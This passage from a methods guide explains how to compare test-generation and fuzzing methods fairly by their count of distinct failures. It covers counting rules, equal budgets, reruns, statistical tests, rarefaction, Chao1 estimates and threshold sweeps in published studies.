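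In practice, one method rarely reaches every group its rivals reach in every run, so the tester has to check a range of counting rules. DreamTest with ranking on the parking task is the best example of a lead that holds across such a range. It found an average of 6.6 novel failures against 2.7 for INDAGO's classifier, and reached the most clusters at almost every k from 2 to 40. The humanoid results with ranking were similar. Xu and colleagues can therefore claim that DreamTest is better on these two tasks without defending a particular k, at least when failures are compared by the padded trajectories they used throughout.

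SimFusion's lead holds across measures in some scenarios but not in others. Sorokin and colleagues report that it had the highest cluster coverage (88%) and the highest entropy (58%) in the highway lane-change scenario. In the emergency-braking scenario, it had the most failures and the highest coverage but the lowest entropy. It also took less time per confirmed failure than the surrogate, averaging 62 seconds, including the time to train its predictor, against 99 seconds.

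When two counting rules rank the methods the same way, the agreement is convincing only if the rules could have produced different rankings. The matching rankings in the road-generation competition are not convincing, because its grid merged so few failures. A stronger check includes at least one rule that merges a substantial share of the failures but still leaves enough groups for the methods to differ.

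## Running and reporting a comparison

Since the counting rule can decide which method wins, a team should settle the rule before it sees any results. The whole procedure has nine steps:

1. Write down the purpose of the count, the counting rule and the main score.
2. Give every method the same budget, including the rollouts and computing time it spends on preparation.
3. Remove failures that no policy could avoid or that the simulator caused, using the same filter for every method.
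4. Rerun the remaining failures to confirm them.
5. Pool the confirmed failures from all methods and runs, and group them once.
6. Score each run separately against those groups.
7. Repeat each method at least ten times, and report intervals and effect sizes.
8. Repeat the scoring over a range of thresholds or numbers of groups.
9. Publish every failure, so that others can recount.

A complete counting rule specifies the representation, the distance, the threshold, the grouping algorithm, the treatment of outliers and the score. In the mug example, changing the threshold, the algorithm or the treatment of outliers was enough to change the result, so a team that leaves one of these unspecified can still pick the winner later. A team can set the threshold using labelled pairs of failures from separate runs. It can also publish its plan before it has results, as Klikovits and colleagues did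 for road shapes. It may add analyses later if it labels them as additions.

### Equal budgets

Schloegel and colleagues found that 8 of the 150 fuzzing papers they reviewed divided computing resources unfairly. In four of these, the new tool got extra time before the clock started for preparation, such as analysing the program. Starting inputs can also differ. In the files released with the fuzzer PolyFuzz, its own starting inputs covered 814 jumps between blocks of code, while those for a rival covered 218. PolyFuzz's developers replied that they had given every tool the same inputs in the published experiments.

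Surrogates make budgets harder to compare because they replace rollouts with computing time. Xu and colleagues gave every method 50 simulator rollouts and reported DreamTest's training time separately. On DonkeyCar, one world model takes about an hour to train, and their best results combine ten models. A search with 50 rollouts takes 25 to 30 minutes, or about half a minute per rollout, so at least 1,000 more rollouts could run in the ten hours spent on training. The best method without a surrogate found 0.7 novel failures per 50 rollouts. At that rate, it would find 14 in 1,000 rollouts, compared with DreamTest's 12.2.

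DreamTest's lead on this task could therefore disappear if the budget were total computing time and the team searched only once. The lead would return if the team reused the trained models for several searches or tested on a real robot, where rollouts are a much tighter constraint than computing time.

If a search starts from known failures, either the rollouts that produced them count toward the method's budget, or every method gets the same list. In both cases, replays of those failures don't count as discoveries.

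The comparison should include a version of the new method without its main idea. Schloegel and colleagues did this for DARWIN, a fuzzer that uses an evolutionary algorithm to choose how to alter its inputs. When they replaced the algorithm with random choice, they found no significant difference in code coverage.

### Rerunning the failures

INDAGO and DreamTest learn from the log of a policy's training, but the policy keeps changing after each entry, so a logged failure may not happen again. Xu and colleagues reran most of the logged scenarios with the final policy. The last column below gives estimates based on the failure rates they report.

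| Task | Scenarios rerun | Verdicts that changed | Failures that became passes | Share of logged failures that became passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parking | 4,547 | 2.0% | 71 | about 60% |
| Humanoid | 10,658 | 7.9% | 439 | about 59% |
| DonkeyCar | 5,162 | 10.0% | 227 | about 38% |

Most of the scenarios were passes, so only a few verdicts changed, but more than half of the parking and humanoid failures disappeared. Some disappeared because the policy had improved, and others probably by chance.

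Chance failures also distort comparisons between methods. Suppose a policy fails 1% of the time wherever the mug is. A random sampler with 1,000 rollouts would find about ten such failures, scattered along the shelf, and a rule that counts groups would treat most of them as different kinds of failure.

Biagiola and Tonella's rule, which requires more than half of ten runs to fail, removes nearly all of these. It would also have about a 95% chance of discarding a scenario that fails in 30% of runs, although a robot that drops three mugs in ten needs repair. A team that cares about such scenarios can set a lower threshold, provided it does so in advance. Xu and colleagues ran each of the 50 proposed scenarios only once and acknowledge that the resulting counts are noisy.

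### Scoring in a space that no method searched

As with AutoFuzz, a method that searches for variety has an advantage if the score measures variety in the same way. This also affected FishFuzz, a fuzzer that Schloegel and colleagues re-examined. FishFuzz keeps inputs that reach new code, as many fuzzers do, but it also treated the memory-error checks added to the program as code to explore. Its developers then measured every fuzzer's coverage on a version of the program that included those checks. On cxxfilt, FishFuzz covered 8.44% more than AFL++ by that measure, but only 1.69% more when Schloegel and colleagues used a standard one.

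In Bayesian optimisation, the advantage can come from the surrogate. A Gaussian process has a *kernel*, a function that determines how much the result of one scenario affects the prediction for another. A common choice is

k(x, x′) = exp(−d(x, x′)² / 2ℓ²)

where d is a distance between scenarios and ℓ sets how quickly the influence fades. After one noise-free rollout at x, the uncertainty at x′ is √(1 − k²) times its original value. That is 10% at a distance of 0.1ℓ and 80% at a distance of ℓ, so an exploratory optimiser tends to move about ℓ away before it tries again. If the tester scores failures with the same d and a threshold slightly below ℓ, almost every exploratory step that fails will count as a new failure.

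The extra failures may be worthless if d also counts parameters that don't matter, such as the brightness of the wall, because the optimiser can then raise its score by repeating one failure against different walls. Quality-diversity search has the same advantage when methods are scored by the number of cells they fill in its own grid.

If a method leads only in the space it searched, the result shows that the search achieved its objective, but not that it found more kinds of failure. The tester should therefore also score the failures in a second space that none of the compared methods used. If the methods searched over set-ups, the tester can compare event strings or trajectories. Zhao and colleagues did something similar when they scored scenes with a separate image network. The second space should differ substantially from the first. Pictures of the opening scene, for example, add little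 because they mostly repeat the information in the scenario parameters.

### Repeated runs

Search methods depend on random numbers, so two runs of the same method can give quite different counts. Of the 150 papers that Schloegel and colleagues reviewed, 73% reported no measure of uncertainty and 88% reported no effect size.

Suppose the mug team runs each method five times and counts the groups that each run reaches:

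| Method | Groups reached in each run | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 2, 3, 1, 2 | 2.0 |
| B | 4, 3, 3, 2, 4 | 3.2 |

A common effect size is Vargha and Delaney's Â₁₂, the chance that a random run of one method beats a random run of the other, with ties counting as half. Of the 25 possible pairs, B wins 19 and ties 5, so Â₁₂ is 21.5/25, or 0.86, where 0.5 would mean no difference.

A *permutation test* measures how often chance alone would produce a gap this large. There are 252 ways to divide the ten scores into two sets of five, and 26 of them give a difference in means of at least 1.2 in either direction, so p is 0.10. Five runs per method are too few to establish the effect, though it looks large. With ten runs per method and the same difference and spread of scores, p would be about 0.01.

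Schloegel and colleagues recommend at least ten runs, with permutation or bootstrap tests. They warn against the popular Mann–Whitney U test for small samples because it uses only the order of the scores. With three runs per method, it cannot reach the 5% level, however far apart the methods' scores are.

A tester can get an interval for the difference by bootstrapping, which means drawing runs at random with replacement many times and recomputing the difference each time. The middle 95% of these differences form the interval. The tester should resample whole runs instead of individual failures, because failures from one run of an optimiser depend on each other.

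Comparing many methods in pairs can produce false positives. Ten methods make 45 pairs, so at the 5% level about two pairs would appear to differ even if all ten methods were equally good. Schloegel and colleagues recommend first testing whether any of the methods differ, then using pairwise tests that correct for the number of comparisons.

Significance tests can change how a reader sees a headline result. The best DreamTest combination found 29% more novel failures than the best competing method on parking, 22% more on the humanoid and 79% more on DonkeyCar. The parking and DonkeyCar differences were significant (p = 0.019 and 0.005), but the humanoid difference could be due to chance (p = 0.10).

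### When one method has more failures

A method with more failures has had more chances to reach a new group. A *discovery curve* plots the number of groups reached against the number of rollouts. It usually rises quickly and then flattens, as the common groups run out. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) reports a one-week run of AFL on an image-processing program, in which AFL had found an estimated 77.6% of the program's reachable paths after 12 hours, 97.7% after a day and 99.7% after a week. The curves of two methods can cross, so a method that leads after 100 rollouts may trail after 1,000. Publishing the whole curve lets readers look up the result for the number of rollouts they plan to run.

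Ecologists have the same problem when they compare the number of species in samples of different sizes. Their solution, *rarefaction*, is to calculate how many species a smaller random sample would contain on average. If a method has N failures, of which nₖ are in group k, then m failures drawn at random reach on average

Σ [1 − C(N − nₖ, m) / C(N, m)]

groups, where C(N, m) is the number of ways to choose m items from N. A has six failures in one group and two in another. There are 70 ways to draw four of its eight failures, and 15 of them miss the smaller group, so the average is 2 − 15/70, or 1.79.

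| Failures drawn | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's average number of groups | 1 | 1.43 | 1.64 | 1.79 | 2 |
| B's average number of groups | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | – |

B's four failures reach four groups, so B's failures are more varied even at equal numbers.

Rarefaction shouldn't replace the count at equal budgets because, like entropy, it can fall when a method finds more failures. If B found ten more failures between 4 and 5 cm, the average number of groups among four of its failures drawn at random would drop from 4 to 1.86. The discovery curve shows which method finds more kinds of failure for a given budget, while rarefaction shows how much of a method's lead comes from finding more failures.

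### Estimating the groups that nobody found

Ecologists also estimate how many species a sample has missed, and Böhme applied their methods to software testing. The idea is that groups seen only once or twice indicate how many remain unseen. If f₁ is the number of groups with exactly one failure, f₂ the number with exactly two, and S the number of groups found, the *Chao1* estimate of the total is approximately

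S + f₁² / (2f₂), or S + f₁(f₁ − 1)/2 if f₂ is zero.

B found four groups, each once, so the estimate is 4 + 4 × 3/2 = 10. The exact formula multiplies the second term by (n − 1)/n, which gives 8.5 if n is the number of B's failures (4) and 9.8 if n is the number of its rollouts (30).

Such a small sample makes the estimate very uncertain. If B's last failure had been at 4.6 cm instead of 26 cm, B would have three groups, two seen once and one seen twice, and the estimate would drop from 10 to 5. Chao1 is meant as a lower bound only on average. In the mug example, the sweep of every whole centimetre found failures only in the four groups that B had reached, so 10 is probably far too high.

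The related Good–Turing formula estimates the chance that the next test will reveal a new distinct failure as f₁/n. For B this is 4/30, or 13%.

These formulas assume that each test is an independent draw and that the chance of hitting each group stays the same. Random sampling meets both conditions, but an optimiser breaks them because it chooses each scenario based on earlier results. For A, f₁ is 0 and f₂ is 1, so Chao1 estimates 2 groups in total and Good–Turing estimates a zero chance of finding another, although B found two groups that A missed. In these formulas, repeated failures lower the estimate of what remains to be found, but A repeated its failures because it kept testing similar scenarios.

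Böhme calls this problem adaptive sampling bias. AFL has it too, since it alters inputs that previously reached new code. In tests of AFL on six programs, the bias shrank as the runs got longer. However, the one-week run in his example generated 973 million inputs, and robot tests usually have far fewer rollouts. Ten minutes into that run, the formula predicted that AFL would cover 71.7% of the code by minute 15, but AFL covered 83.3%.

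We don't yet know whether the estimators are reliable for fuzzing. Before collecting results, Liyanage, Attanayake and colleagues (2025) published *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing*, a plan to test 12 of them. They will generate artificial programs in which they know how much code is reachable. On 32 real programs, where they don't know this, they will group the inputs into time intervals of different lengths, such as 15 or 60 minutes, and check whether the estimate changes, which it shouldn't because the choice of interval is arbitrary.

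For robot falsification, it is safer to treat each complete run as one draw, because runs with different random seeds are independent even if the rollouts within them aren't. The tester then replaces f₁ and f₂ with the number of groups found in exactly one run and in exactly two runs. Suppose ten runs of A found nine groups in total, three of them in only one run and two in exactly two runs. The estimate is 9 + 0.9 × 3²/(2 × 2), or about 11. This estimates how many groups A could find if the team kept repeating runs with the same budget indefinitely, so it doesn't count groups that A never reaches.

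### Two published threshold sweeps

Two papers from 2026 outside robotics show what a threshold sweep can and can't establish. In *One Fuzzer, Many Reasoners*, Wen, Yu and colleagues (2026) test systems that combine a neural network with explicit reasoning, such as one that reads a picture of a Sudoku and solves it. They alter an input without changing its correct answer, and count a failure if the system's answer becomes wrong. Both of their search methods weight and combine several warning signs of failure. RCW keeps the weights fixed during a search, while CSG adjusts them.

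The paper groups failures that started from the same input, gave the same wrong answer and produced similar activations in the network. Here the threshold is a similarity, so a higher value gives more groups. The table compares the paper's methods with TensorFuzz, the best of the five existing methods it tested.

| Counting rule | TensorFuzz | RCW | CSG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every failure counts | 27,940 | 74,506 | 74,003 |
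| One per input and wrong answer | 5,610 | 10,719 | 11,311 |
| Similarity threshold 0.95 | 5,910 | 10,982 | 11,659 |
| Similarity threshold 0.98 | 6,210 | 11,508 | 12,058 |
| Similarity threshold 0.99 | 6,590 | 12,021 | 12,638 |

RCW and CSG each found about 2.7 times as many raw failures as TensorFuzz, and 1.8 to 2.0 times as many under every other counting rule. RCW found slightly more raw failures than CSG, but CSG leads by about 5% under all the rules that remove duplicates. The totals have no uncertainty intervals, so either difference between RCW and CSG could be noise.

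The sweep covers only a narrow range. Wen and colleagues never merge failures from different inputs or with different wrong answers, so no threshold can bring the counts below those in the second row. If a network misreads a certain kind of 3 as an 8, that one defect is counted again for every puzzle it affects. Wen and colleagues therefore describe the groups as observed behaviours, not verified root causes.

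The comparison is also somewhat circular because one of the five warning signs in RCW and CSG is how much the activations differ from earlier ones. This probably didn't decide the result, since that sign had at most 11% of the weight in RCW, TensorFuzz also searches for new activations, and the ranking is the same in the second row, which doesn't use activations.

Jung and Na (2026), in *Logarithmic Scores, Power-Law Discoveries*, had 32 AI judges talk with a chatbot on 15 tasks and write down any issues they noticed. After merging similar issues, they found that N judges discover about 7.8 × N^0.69 distinct ones. At 32 judges, merging removed 75% of the raw findings.

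The exponent of 0.69 depends on the similarity threshold, which was set at 0.65 after inspection of the groups. Across seven thresholds from 0.50 to 0.80, the exponent ranged from 0.47 to 0.90. It stayed below 1 at every threshold, so each additional judge adds fewer new issues than the one before. The size of this effect is much less certain, since doubling the number of judges would yield 39% more issues with an exponent of 0.47 and 87% more with 0.90.

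### Publishing the failures

Readers who disagree with a counting rule can apply their own if they have the failures. Schloegel and colleagues looked at 289 fuzzing papers and found that 74% published their code, but only 11% shared other data. For a robot comparison, a useful release includes, for each rollout:

- the scenario parameters and the random seed
- the trajectory and the verdict, including the results of any reruns
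- the method and run that produced it, and its position in that run

Others can draw discovery curves from each failure's position in the rollout sequence. The release should also include the passing rollouts, which readers need to weight the parameters, and the versions of the policy and the simulator.

### Checking a claim of "more unique failures"

- **What makes two failures the same?** Without a stated distance and threshold, a reader can't interpret the number.
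- **Did the rule merge anything?** If the number of unique failures is close to the raw count, the rule has probably removed only exact repeats.
- **Did all the methods share one set of groups?** Grouping each method's failures separately can reward a method for finding less.
- **Did the winner search in the space used for scoring?** If so, look for a second score.
- **Were the budgets equal?** Check the training time, the tuning runs and the starting failures.
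- **Could any policy have passed, and did the failures recur?** Unsolvable scenarios and chance failures can inflate either side.
- **How many runs were there, and how much did they vary?** Be cautious with fewer than ten runs or no interval.
- **Does the lead survive a coarser rule?** A lead at a single threshold, or only at very fine ones, may reflect the number of failures more than their variety.
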